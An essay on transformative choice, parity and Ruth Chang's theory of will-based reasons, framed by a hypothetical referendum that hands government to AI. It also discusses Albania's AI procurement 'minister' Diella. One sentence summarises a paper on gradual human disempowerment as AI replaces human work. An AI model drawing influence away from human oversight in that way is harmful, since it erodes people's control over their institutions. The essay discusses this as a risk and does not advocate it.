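# Commitment, self-making and opting: whether a society could decide to value a life run by AI

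## Choices that reasons do not settle, and the case of government by AI

Some choices change the values of the people who make them. Having a first child is the usual example, and religious conversion is another. Philosophers have mostly discussed such choices in individual lives, but a whole society could face one too, perhaps in deciding whether to be governed by artificial intelligence.

Suppose that a country holds a referendum on a charter under which AI systems would set the national budget, plan the cities and decide ordinary court cases. No later vote or parliament could repeal it. The charter passes by 55 per cent to 45. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, the systems are good at this work, so people disagree mainly about what sort of life they want to lead. The vote is puzzling because many supporters admit that they do not value a life run by AI. Like everyone else, they are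 attached to political argument and elections. But they expect that after some years under the charter they will value the new life and be glad that they voted for it.

Opponents find this absurd because the supporters are counting on the approval of people who do not exist yet and whom the charter itself would produce. Supporters reply, reasonably, that parents often do the same thing. Many people who feel little for babies have one anyway, trusting that they will love it when it comes, and few of us think they are mad.

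### Reasons and expected utility

Here, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. If a meal is healthy, that is a reason to eat it, and if it costs a week's wages, that is a reason not to. These are given reasons, which count regardless of what the chooser wills. If AI budgeting would cut waste, that is a given reason to vote for the charter. Under the charter, citizens could never again dismiss whoever taxes them, and that is a given reason to vote against it. Reasons settle a choice when, taken together, they favour one option over all the others.

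Reasons often settle a choice, but sometimes they leave open one that hardly matters. A shopper in front of a row of identical boxes of corn flakes has a reason to take a box but no reason to take any particular one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, an Israeli philosopher who wrote about both very small and very big decisions, called this "picking" and thought it senseless to deliberate over it. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"*, an Oxford University Press blog post on her work, gives the corn flakes example and contrasts it with planning the week's groceries. The planner has fairly steady tastes, a bank balance and some idea of prices, and can weigh the pros and cons of each item.

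The two options in the charter vote differ enormously, so picking one arbitrarily would be frivolous. But weighing them may not show that one is better. Self-government and good administration may be so different that neither is better than the other, yet they are not equally good either. Or the difficulty may arise because the vote would change the values that people use to weigh the options.

Expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, makes that second difficulty easier to see. For each option, the chooser lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much she values it (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

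expected utility = (p₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × u₂) + …

The rational option is the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team that has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A win pays $105 and a loss costs the $100, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. Not betting is worth nothing, so a person who cares only about the money should bet. Some rules are more cautious. Under maximin, for example, a person should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means not betting. But applying maximin also requires knowing how good or bad each outcome is.

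Those values have to come from somebody's preferences at some time. The choice of time matters greatly for the charter but not for the bet, because the gambler wants money both before and after the match. To illustrate with invented numbers, take one supporter and suppose that the charter has a 0.8 chance of working well, and that self-government continues unchanged if the charter fails at the ballot.

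| Outcome | Utility by the supporter's present values | Utility by the values she expects to acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Charter passes and works well (0.8) | 2 | 9 |
| Charter passes and works badly (0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| Self-government continues | 6 | 4 |

The charter is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, by her present values, and self-government is worth 6, so she should vote no. The charter is worth 7.2 by the values she expects to acquire, and self-government is worth 4, so she should vote yes. Both calculations are correct, but they don't determine which set of values she should use. She can't decide by comparing 7.2 with 6 either, because the two figures are on different scales, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

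Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, has proposed combining the columns. A person gives a weight to each of her past, present and future selves, then chooses the option with the highest weighted total. In this example the charter loses if the supporter gives her present values more than about 42 per cent of the weight, and wins if she gives them less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, L. A. Paul, whose work set off most of the recent debate, objects that the method treats a person's future self as someone else, and that it assumes the two scales can meaningfully share a unit. The first objection seems weaker for a country than for a person, because most of the people living under the charter in sixty years will in fact be different people. The second is as serious for a country as for a person. Even with a common unit, someone still has to choose the weights, which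 seems to repeat the original disagreement.

### Choices that change the chooser

Paul counts an experience as transformative only if it is both epistemically and personally transformative. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like when she could not have learned this any other way. A personally transformative one changes her core preferences, her goals or her way of going about life. A first taste of Vegemite is probably only epistemically transformative, while becoming a parent, Paul argues, is both. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have a transformative experience. The charter vote looks like one, since nobody in the country knows what it is like to live under the charter and its supporters predict that their values will shift.

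Many philosophers doubt that people are as ignorant beforehand as Paul claims. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who has looked inside had a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It is surely rational to look, even with no idea what one will see.

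These are good replies for parenthood, because billions of people have already become parents. They help the charter's supporters much less, because no country has yet adopted a charter. Even the second country to adopt one would face a problem that Sarah Moss raises about childbirth. A person can learn little from statistics about how others found it until she can rule out belonging to some group for whom the figures are different.

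A trial might narrow the gap. Amy Kind argues that imagination can build up in steps, from babysitting to parenthood. A country could likewise hand one city's planning to AI for five years and see how people took to it. But people can cancel a trial, and they may respond quite differently to an arrangement they cannot cancel.

Better information would remove only half of the difficulty. The main problem for the charter vote is that the supporter's values would change. Even if she knew exactly what life under the charter was like and how her values would change, she would still have two sets of numbers, one based on her present values and one on her later values, and no rule for which to use.

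### How far governments have gone

An AI-administered society is one in which AI systems, rather than citizens or their representatives, make most public decisions. Many officials already use AI in societies that are not AI-administered. A procurement officer who asks a chatbot to draft a tender can reject the draft, and is accountable for it if she doesn't. But if she approves four hundred recommendations a day without reading them, the system is making the decisions, even though she signs them. The test is whether a person could decide otherwise and sometimes does.

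Albania has probably gone furthest towards government by AI, at least in name. In January 2025 its government launched Diella, a chatbot that guided people through an online portal for public services. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of the new cabinet. Its job was to clean up public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works, and Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). A week later Diella's avatar addressed parliament from a screen. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a chamber of 140 (Fortune, 2025). This was some way from a charter vote, because parliament was voting on a whole government's plans and nobody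 asked the public whether it wanted an AI minister.

The arrangements were more ordinary than the title. The Tirana Times reported that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, so a human politician answers for it. The web magazine DESIblitz describes a plan to use the system at four points in a tender, with a human expert signing off each time: drafting the terms of reference, setting the eligibility criteria, setting the price ceiling and checking the bidders' documents. Used this way, AI is a tool for officials, provided that the experts read its work before approving it.

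Even the tool was slow to arrive. In February 2026 Shehu found that Diella was still a chatbot, and an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. On 7 October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still said only that the use of AI in procurement would start within the autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of "next year", which may be the same deadline or a later one.

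Then on 17 November Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella would oversee the process, while the headline of Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) said it would help businesses. These are different jobs, and neither is the same as awarding a contract. Ina Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

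Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and as of August 2026 prosecutors had indicted nobody. The affair still bears on the charter, because someone has to build, run and repair the systems that govern, and a vote to hand power to AI may in practice hand much of it to those people.

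Other examples from the region are more modest. Albania set out to use ChatGPT regularly in its work on joining the European Union, according to the College of Europe's *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe*. In July 2026 the Albanian news site Albeu.com reported on an analysis of the Western Balkans, which found that public administrations there were using AI tools more and more often, without a full legal framework to regulate them (*Inteligjenca Artificiale në Ballkanin Perëndimor po zgjerohet*, 2026).

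That sort of growth can happen without a referendum. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without ever deciding to, as AI replaces human work in one place after another. The charter's voters are at least making a decision, so we can ask whether they are making it well.

### Committing and opting

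Two philosophical accounts might help the 55 per cent. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that when given reasons do not settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it. If a country can do this too, the supporters could claim that they made the charter right for them by committing to it. They would not need to base their case on how they will feel in twenty years.

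Ullmann-Margalit offers the supporters less comfort. For her, a decision that replaces the values by which one would judge it is a case of opting. She thinks nobody can opt on fully rational grounds, though she hoped that people might at least do it reasonably. On her account, no calculation can vindicate the supporters, so they should stop looking for one.

Both accounts start from individuals, each with one life and one will. The first question is whether committing or opting works even for them. If it does, the second is whether a society can do the same when 45 per cent of its voters wanted the opposite. If a society can, the third is whether the result would be legitimate, and so bind both the people who lost the vote and children who had no vote.

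## When neither option is better and they are not equal

Chang's account of commitment depends on there being choices that given reasons leave open, and these must be less trivial than a choice between two boxes of corn flakes. One of her examples is a student deciding between law, which would give her financial security, and philosophy, which would give her intellectual excitement. The student has looked into both. Neither seems better overall, and they don't seem equally good.

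In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls this a hard choice. Each option is better in some respects, and the chooser can't rank them even when she takes everything relevant into account. The term is slightly misleading, because a painful choice may not be hard in this sense. Cutting off your arm to save your life is dreadful, but it is clearly the better option.

### Three explanations that Chang rejects

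A choice can be hard even for someone who isn't missing any information, so the student's difficulty need not mean that one career is better and she just can't tell which. Chang gives the example of someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, when all that matters is which tastes better to her right now. If she finds neither tastier, no expert can correct her. The desserts might still be equally tasty, but the small-improvement argument below should rule that out.

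Chang (2012) admits in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* that careers are not like desserts, since nobody has that sort of authority over how well her life will go. For careers, she relies on practical certainty, which means being sure enough to act, given what is at stake. A man walking to work who wonders whether he left the kitchen light on should keep walking if he is fairly sure he switched it off, but he would need to be surer about the gas. Chang thinks we can also be practically certain that neither of two careers is better. She argues that if the truth about such things were always out of reach, we might as well toss a coin instead of agonising. That seems too quick, because a student who can never be certain which career is better may still improve her odds of choosing it by thinking.

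Chang argues that incommensurability can't be what makes a choice hard. Two goods are incommensurable when there is no common unit for measuring them, as with security and excitement. But people often rank things that they can't measure. Everybody knows that a lifetime achievement adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie, even though there is no unit for comparing them.

Incomparability is a more serious rival. Chang calls two things incomparable if we can say how they don't compare (neither is better, and they aren't equal) but not how they do. She doubts that hard choices are like this, because people seem to make them rationally. After much thought, the student may conclude that she has most reason to go into philosophy, and it is hard to see how she could if the two careers can't be compared.

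Joseph Raz, a leading defender of incomparability, answers that wanting an option can be enough to make choosing it rational. If a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, for example, you can rationally choose the pear because you want it. Chang objects that if the want was relevant all along, we already took it into account when we judged the fruits incomparable, so Raz counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, bringing it in now changes the choice we started with.

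She adds that each way of comparing seems to call for its own response. If one option is better, we take it, and if the two are equal, we can flip a coin. If they don't compare at all, we can only leap, as Sartre thought a young man must when choosing between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Most people who choose a career don't think they are making that kind of leap.

Raz need not accept this. He thinks a person may rationally choose any option that isn't worse than another, and incomparable options pass that test. Chang replies that he is treating practical reason as if it were a narrower domain, such as the law. Her case against incomparability therefore depends on her claim that justified choice requires comparison, which is much of what they disagree about. If Raz is right, many choices are left to the will. Once a person has ruled out the worse options, she chooses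 among the rest, but choosing doesn't give her a new reason.

### The small-improvement argument

The student's two careers might still be equally good. To test this, suppose the law firm offers her a little more money. Chang's argument, which judges both options as careers for this student, goes as follows.

1. Law is neither better nor worse than philosophy.
2. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
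3. Law with the raise is not better than philosophy.
4. So law and philosophy are not equally good. If they were, we could substitute philosophy for law in step 2, and law with the raise would be better than philosophy, which contradicts step 3.
5. So law is not better than philosophy, not worse, and not equally good.

If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it the better option. But a small improvement to one of the student's options doesn't make it better than the other. Chang cites a study by Messerli and Reuter (2016) which suggests that people do make judgements like the student's. She also insists that the covering consideration, the respect in which we compare the options, stay the same throughout. Otherwise one could make an option seem better by adding something irrelevant, such as a beach holiday.

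Suppose, using invented numbers, that law scores 9 out of ten for money and 4 for meaning, while philosophy scores 4 for money and 9 for meaning. Suppose also that any weight w on money from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, and that the rest goes to meaning. Law's overall score is then 9w + 4(1 − w), and philosophy's is 4w + 9(1 − w). The raise lifts law's money score to 9.2.

| Weight on money | Law | Law with the raise | Philosophy |
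|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.08 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.12 | 6.0 |

Philosophy is better if money gets a weight of 0.4 and law is better if it gets 0.6, with or without the raise, even though the raise improves law at every weight. Without the raise, the careers tie only at 0.5. If they were equal, they would tie at every reasonable weight, and the raise would put law ahead at all of them. Law's money score would have to exceed 11.5, on a scale that stops at ten, for law to be better at every reasonable weight. Chrisoula Andreou has argued that even large improvements can fail to settle such choices, which makes it odd to call the options "roughly equal".

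This is not Chang's definition of parity. She doubts that units for such scores exist, and her *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves that parity is incompatible with representing an option's value as an interval of numbers. The table shows only that the argument's judgements are consistent with one another, and people who reject parity can use it too.

The argument is also a problem for expected utility theory, which gives each option a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so single utilities can't represent how the student's careers compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, concludes that standard choice theory is wrong to assume that a person must prefer one option, prefer the other or be indifferent.

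### The chaining argument

Raz and others took the small-improvement argument to show that the options are incomparable. Chang suspects that they, like the rest of us, have missed a fourth relation, parity, just as people who recognised only "better" and "worse" would miss equality. Such people would call two equally good things incomparable because neither word applied.

Chang argues for a fourth relation by asking who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Suppose that neither was and that they weren't equally creative. Now imagine Talentlessi, whom Yitzhak Benbaji's *A Context-Sensitive Semantics of Gradability* describes as a very bad sculptor. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Next imagine a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang's key premise is that a small difference along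 one dimension can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative, they must be related in some fourth way.

This kind of argument can be used to prove almost anything. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "is comparable with" is vague, as "heap" is, and that Chang's argument illicitly depends on this vagueness. Elson adds that if the phrase is precise instead, comparability may end at a sharp point, and Chang can't simply assume that no small step crosses it.

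The two careers give an example of such a point. A legal job that scores 3 for money and 4 for meaning is worse than philosophy in both respects. If its money score rises by 0.1 at a time, philosophy wins at every reasonable weight until the score reaches 7.4, and from then on law wins at some of them. So a small step along one dimension does change how the careers are related. Chang would say that law has gone from being worse to being on a par, Raz would say that it has become incomparable, and the numbers fit either description.

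*Parity and Comparability* (2016) similarly objects that Chang's premise may beg the question. Martijn Boot (2009) rejects the premise and thinks the small-improvement argument supports Raz after all. These objections look strong, and the chaining argument probably won't persuade anyone who already believes in incomparability. Chang wanted to loosen the assumption that there are only three relations, and did not expect her argument to convince the sceptics.

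Chang's later account of parity may do more to persuade them. When one option is better, the difference in value favours it. When the options are equally good, the difference is zero. Chang thinks that a difference can also be greater than zero and favour neither, because values have qualities as well as quantities. Sorbet is tart and refreshing, while pie is sweet and comforting. They are similarly tasty, but in such different ways that "exactly equal" seems the wrong description. Parity also behaves differently from equality. Law with the raise is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy is on a par with law without the raise, but law with the raise is better than law without it.

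### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome thinks hard cases are borderline cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and one more hair won't change that. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that law is a better career than philosophy, and a small raise won't change that. On this view, each weight in the table is one acceptable way of making "better career" precise. Law with the raise beats plain law on every weight, so it is definitely better. It beats philosophy on only some, so it is indeterminate whether it is better than philosophy.

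This view is attractive because everyone has to accept vagueness anyway, and "better career" is surely vague. Broome also argues that parity leaves no room for vagueness where we would expect it. Compare Stonehenge with a long row of churches, each a little more impressive than the one before. The first churches are clearly less impressive than Stonehenge and the last are clearly more impressive. Suppose some in the middle are definitely neither. The boundaries of that group are presumably vague, so near the lower one there will be a church that is definitely not more impressive than Stonehenge, though it is unclear whether it is less impressive. Broome thinks this combination is enough to make the church less impressive, in which case the boundary wasn't vague after all. Not everyone accepts that principle, but even without it Broome can say that he explains the student's hesitation without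 introducing anything new.

*Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2021) gives two replies, which Chang summarises in *Selected Publications*, the annotated list on her website. The first is that when it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can stipulate where the line goes and nothing is left over, but something does seem to be left over if the student stipulates that money counts for 0.55. A review of the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* explains that for Chang this remainder exists whether or not anyone feels it. In the second reply, the student might give up the better-paid law job for philosophy, then later give up philosophy for the original, lower-paid law job, ending up with less than she could have had. Chang thinks this can be rational in hard cases, where part of the point is to be able to change direction, but not in vague ones.

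Neither reply is decisive. A believer in vagueness can say that the student feels a remainder because much more depends on where she draws the line than on who counts as bald. And her sense of loss seems at least as awkward for Chang, who has to explain why it is rational.

If Broome is right, the will has a smaller role. Elson, who shares the vagueness view, argues in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* (2022) that a person may take either option but can't create a reason just by willing it. If reasons depend on desires, though, a person may be able to change her reasons indirectly. The student could see a therapist who strengthens her desire for law, or one who strengthens her desire for philosophy. This is ordinary cause and effect, so it may go wrong, and people shouldn't use it to escape the reasons they already have. A smoker who ought to quit shouldn't dwell on the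 horrors of withdrawal to talk himself out of quitting. But if he does, and his desires really change, his reasons change too. An opponent of the charter might see its supporters as being like this smoker.

Ignorance may still explain the student's hesitation. The small-improvement argument starts from the judgement that law is neither better nor worse than philosophy, and a student in doubt isn't entitled to that judgement. She can say only that she can't tell which is better, and a small raise won't help her to tell. Suppose that the correct weight on money is 0.55. Then law is better, by 6.75 to 6.25. But a student who knows only that the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 will hesitate both before and after the raise, just as she would if the careers were on a par. Donald Regan has defended a view of this sort, and Moritz Schulz discusses the dispute in *Parity versus Ignorance* (2023).

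It is hard to see what could make 0.55 the right weight for this student and 0.54 the wrong one. If there is a right weight, though, her will can only act on her best guess about it. However wholeheartedly she committed herself to philosophy, law would still be the better career.

### Deliberating between permissible options

Chang also argues from how people deliberate. If we learn that two tins of beans are exactly alike, we stop thinking and take one. But if we conclude that neither of two houses is better and that they aren't equal, we keep thinking, and this doesn't seem a waste of time. She suggests that at this point we are creating reasons as well as examining them.

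Elson's more ordinary explanation is that thinking often takes little effort and is sometimes useful. Before a trip to Texas, Elson found what looked like the best travel insurance, kept searching, and then bought the same policy. The extra search brought some reassurance and might have turned up a better policy. A prisoner who already knows which of two escape plans is better may sensibly go over it for the hour before he can act. The options were not on a par in either case. People also don't agonise over two bunches of bananas, one riper and one bigger, though neither bunch is better overall.

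Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, thinks this doesn't go far enough, because sometimes we are required to deliberate. In his example, Mary, an academic, has advised many colleagues about early retirement and has always found that retiring and staying were on a par. Now she has to decide whether to retire early herself. She has every reason to think she is like the others, so she can be practically certain that either choice is permissible. It would still be bizarre for her to choose without thinking about her own case.

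Tenenbaum's explanation is that a rational person chooses an option for reasons that really support it. Suppose a menu has a fairly tasty and fairly healthy asparagus soup, a tastier soufflé and healthier broccoli. You can sensibly order the soup because it is both tasty and healthy, but ordering it only for its taste would be a mistake, since the soufflé is tastier. Mary would make the same mistake if she retired to live near her family in Minnesota after deleting the email that said she could keep her job and work from there. Retiring to write a novel might have been fine. She could know that some reasons would justify retiring without knowing whether hers do.

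Tenenbaum supports this with the case of Jeri, who marries, divorces and changes careers whenever an excellent planner says so, without learning why. Something seems badly wrong with Jeri's life even if the planner is always right. Voters on the charter might want to consider this case, although they would presumably still decide for themselves whom to marry.

Tenenbaum also doubts that Chang can explain Mary's deliberation. If given reasons favoured becoming a retired person over remaining a professor, the options wouldn't be on a par. If they don't, Mary has no reasons to base her deliberation on when she creates her new reason. She actually thinks about money, students and grandchildren, just as she would if one option might be better.

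Chang responded in the same journal, the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*, with "What's so Hard about Hard Choices?" (2024). She argues that the special difficulty is one of will. The student has to put herself behind one career and so make it true that she has most reason to pursue it. Tenenbaum finds the difficulty in working out what our aims involve, but Chang says we have to do that in easy choices as well. Tenenbaum then replied with "The Hard Things about Hard Choices?" (2024).

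Chang and Tenenbaum may be explaining different things. Tenenbaum's answer explains well why Mary should check her email, which Chang's does little to explain. Chang is interested in what Mary does if she has checked everything, found good grounds for retiring and equally respectable grounds for staying, and still has to decide.

Tenenbaum does find an element of truth in voluntarism, the view that we can create reasons by willing. If Mary retires to write a novel, she will have reason to keep her mornings free, which she might not have had if she had retired to take up fencing. But she gets that reason from carrying out a choice she has already made, whereas Chang needs a reason that can favour one option while the choice is still open.

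## How a commitment can create a reason

Choices often give people new reasons, and there is usually nothing mysterious about this. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, gives the example of someone who orders a burger and so has a reason to order a cold beer with it rather than a hot eggnog. Ordering the burger triggers this reason because, given her tastes, it was already true that she would have reason to order beer if she had a burger coming. Similarly, someone who punches a man on the nose acquires a reason to make amends, and people who have a baby acquire reasons to look after it, even if they had it by accident.

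A triggered reason, like Mary's reason to keep her mornings free for her novel, comes too late to help anyone choose. Chang thinks the student torn between law and philosophy can give herself a reason before she chooses, because an act of will can ground a reason as well as trigger one. What grounds a reason is what makes it a reason. A general truth about burgers and beer grounds the diner's reason. But if the student commits to doing meaningful work, her commitment itself makes the meaningfulness of philosophy a new reason for her to choose it. No general truth grounds this reason, because a principle like "If you choose something, you have a reason to choose it" would be absurd.

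One fact can be both a given reason and a reason that comes from your will. Suppose your child wants a toy. That is a given reason to buy it, because it is good for the child to feel safe and happy. If you have also committed to the child's needs and interests, your will gives you a second reason to buy it, with the same content.

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, tries to make this seem less like magic by comparing it with inventing a word. A teacher choosing papers to assign decides that "glig" will mean clearly written, interesting and insightful. From then on it means that for her, simply because she decided it. Nobody else has to use the word, and will-based reasons likewise apply only to the person who wills them. If I could will a reason for you while you willed the opposite for yourself, your reasons would contradict each other. So a supporter who commits to the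 charter gives her opponents no reason to accept it.

### The steps of hybrid voluntarism

Chang calls her theory hybrid voluntarism because it allows for both given and willed reasons. Her main example is a woman deciding whether to have a child. For simplicity, suppose that all that matters is how well her own life will go.

1. She weighs the given reasons. A child might enrich her life in ways she can't foresee, and might also keep her from achieving what she wants in her work. If motherhood would make her suicidal, the given reasons would settle the matter and she should not have a child.
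2. The given reasons run out, because the two lives are on a par. Even a part-time nanny wouldn't make motherhood the better option.
3. She commits to some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child. That is, she puts her will behind having such a bond in her life.
4. Her commitment grounds a will-based reason to have a child.
5. This reason joins the given ones, and together they may give her most reason to have a child.
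6. She goes ahead. She used to be someone for whom the two lives were on a par, and she is now someone who has most reason to be a mother.

Chang calls the third step choosing in a thick sense and the last step choosing in a thin sense. Anyone who selects an option chooses it in the thin sense, whether or not she stands behind it.

The student can take the same steps. In the invented example, law scores 9 for money and 4 for meaning, philosophy scores 4 for money and 9 for meaning, and any weight on money from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. Suppose she commits to meaning, and this narrows the range of weights on money to 0.4 to 0.45.

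| Weight on money | Law | Law with the raise | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 6.08 | 7.0 |
| 0.45 | 6.25 | 6.34 | 6.75 |

Philosophy now scores higher than law throughout, with or without the raise. Money still counts for something, but no salary could make her choose law again. Even a law job rated ten for money would score only 6.7 overall at a weight of 0.45.

Chang allows that we can describe a commitment either as adding a reason or as strengthening an existing one, and the narrower range of weights illustrates the second description. On the first description, the commitment would add points to philosophy's score. It would have to add more than one point, because law was ahead by one point when money got a weight of 0.6. It is unclear what determines how many points the commitment adds. If the student can will her reason to be as strong as she likes, it is a peculiar sort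 of reason, and if she can't, her commitment might be too weak to settle the choice.

### How a choice can change the chooser

In 1999 Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years, had an operation that partly restored his sight. He had broken downhill skiing records before the operation, but after it he struggled to identify Coke cans in a shop. He also had less reason to read Braille and new reasons to visit museums. Chang calls a transformative choice event-based when something that follows it changes the chooser, as the operation and its results changed May.

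In a choice-based transformation, the act of choosing changes the person. Chang's example is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her luxuries to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone. If her flight were cancelled, she would have seen nothing of the war, but on Chang's account she would already have new reasons to live differently. Many real cases are mixed. May, too, might have committed to the goods of a sighted life before his surgery.

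Chang thinks that ordinary theories of rational choice can handle event-based transformations, including those that Ullmann-Margalit had in mind. They can't handle choice-based ones, because they assume that choosing something never gives you a reason to choose it. The charter's supporters have so far relied on event-based transformation, since they expect years of AI administration to lead them to value a life run by AI. A supporter who committed to the charter would change straight away. If the given reasons were on a par, her commitment would give her a reason to vote yes that didn't depend on how she felt later.

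According to Chang, a commitment changes a person's normative character, which consists of her will-based reasons. Her normative character is shallower than her deepest self. Someone can move to the country and become the sort of person who watches the sunset from a porch swing, while keeping all her basic principles. The change can also be tiny. If a beach holiday and a mountain retreat are on a par and you commit to the beach, you become, to a small extent, a beach person.

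People can be wrong about whether they have changed. Chang mentions a man who has committed without noticing. He thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would sacrifice his life for the person he has lived with for decades. But someone who comes home from a rock concert feeling like a new person may not have changed at all.

This definition leaves out much of what we usually mean by character. A man who has always been generous, and has never had to put his will behind it, is generous by character in the everyday sense but not in Chang's. Under this definition, the student also can't cite her new character as evidence that she chose well, because saying that she is now a philosophy person only restates her will-based reason.

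### Committing, promising and intending

By a commitment, Chang means something that a person can do alone, though in everyday speech the word often means a promise to somebody. A promise to Jill takes effect only if Jill is aware of it, but you can commit to Brad Pitt alone in your living room. Chang thinks that romantic comedies show the difference. When the heroine wants the bachelor to commit, she wants him to settle for himself that she is the one, rather than make the kind of promise he might make about her dry cleaning. The promise comes later, at the wedding, and would seem insincere without the commitment.

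A commitment isn't a belief or a desire either, since we can't believe or want something just by deciding to. We can decide to intend something, so a commitment is more like an intention. But an intention is usually a plan to do some particular thing, and a person can commit to a partner without such a plan. An intention also doesn't give anyone a reason to carry it out. You would be inconsistent if you kept an intention to cut off your thumb at noon and didn't act on it, but you would still have no reason to cut it off.

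In Chang's best example, Harry, whom you have been seeing casually, is lying heavily sedated in a hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Emptying it is the nurses' job. But if you had committed to Harry, the full bedpan might strike you as an urgent reason to get up and empty it yourself. Chang thinks that committing to Harry makes his interests reasons for you.

Most people have had an experience like this. But it shows only that the bedpan strikes the committed person as a reason, and someone who had merely grown fond of Harry might feel the same. To show that commitment creates a new kind of reason, Chang has to rule out each alternative, so her case is only as strong as her weakest argument against them.

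### Picking, plumping and drifting

A person who faces options on a par need not commit to either. She may plump for one, that is, pick it arbitrarily. She may also drift, in Chang's sense of going one way without standing behind it. People drift into parenthood because all their friends are having children, or because they are terrified of regretting it on their deathbeds if they don't. They drift into childlessness by never seriously considering whether to have children. Parenthood will still change people who plump for it or drift into it, but the change will not be their own doing.

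Chang also distinguishes picking, which we do only between equally good options. Someone who picks a tin of beans has a reason to take one, because the tins are equally good and it is better to have one than to stand there undecided. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, her 2022 annual lecture to the Society for Applied Philosophy, Chang presents commitment as a fourth rational response alongside favouring an option, disfavouring it and being indifferent, much as parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

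Costella divides the cases differently in *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* (2024), where a choice is hard when the chooser has no overall reason to take one option over the other and both options are ultimate ends. Transformative choices count as hard too. Costella argues that picking is legitimate in hard choices but plumping is impermissible, which supports the common feeling that nobody should choose a life at random. This verdict makes little sense in Chang's vocabulary, because picking requires equal options and the options in a hard choice aren't equal. Costella must therefore be using "picking" for some wider kind of arbitrary choice that still respects what is at stake.

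If Costella is right, the student has a respectable alternative to committing. She could recognise that both careers are worth pursuing for their own sake and that her reasons don't favour either, and then take one without trying to make it the better choice. Many people seem to choose careers this way and work at them happily. Chang can reply that they missed a chance to author their own lives, but she can't call their choice irrational unless she shows that reason requires them to take that chance.

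### The Mafioso

If people can create reasons by willing them, they might be able to create a reason to do anything. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this problem for Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view on which all practical reasons come from the will. Cohen argued that on such a view a Mafioso could have sufficient reason to shoot off his rival's kneecaps simply because he had willed it. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

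Chang replies that given reasons come first. Whenever they favour one option overall, you should take it, and a will-based reason can never change that. Suppose that Harry needs a kidney, and that you are an oncologist close to developing a cancer vaccine who would lose the creative edge you have if you went under anaesthetic. If you have most given reason to keep your kidney, committing to Harry won't change that. Likewise, the Mafioso has most given reason not to shoot, however hard he wills the opposite.

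The reply leaves Chang with an awkward concession, because she lets people create will-based reasons even when one option is better, provided it is indeterminate how much better. The Mafioso may therefore have more reason to shoot than if he had not willed it, though still not enough. Chang thinks this is the right result, and suggests that a woman who has committed to a husband who batters her has less reason to leave than one who never committed, although both should leave. Many people would say that the commitment explains why the woman finds it hard to leave, but deny that it gives her any reason to stay.

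Chang's own view of value raises a further difficulty. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity* she holds that one thing can be better than another, or be what someone ought to do, only relative to a covering consideration, such as morality or the person's well-being. Morality clearly counts against shooting his rival in the knees. But suppose the Mafioso asks only what would be best for his career. Shooting and sparing might then be on a par, and he could will himself a decisive reason to shoot. Chang would presumably say that he has misjudged what matters in his choice, and he surely has. But then a judgement about which considerations matter is what rules out the shooting, and Chang's ranking of given reasons above willed ones can't supply that judgement.

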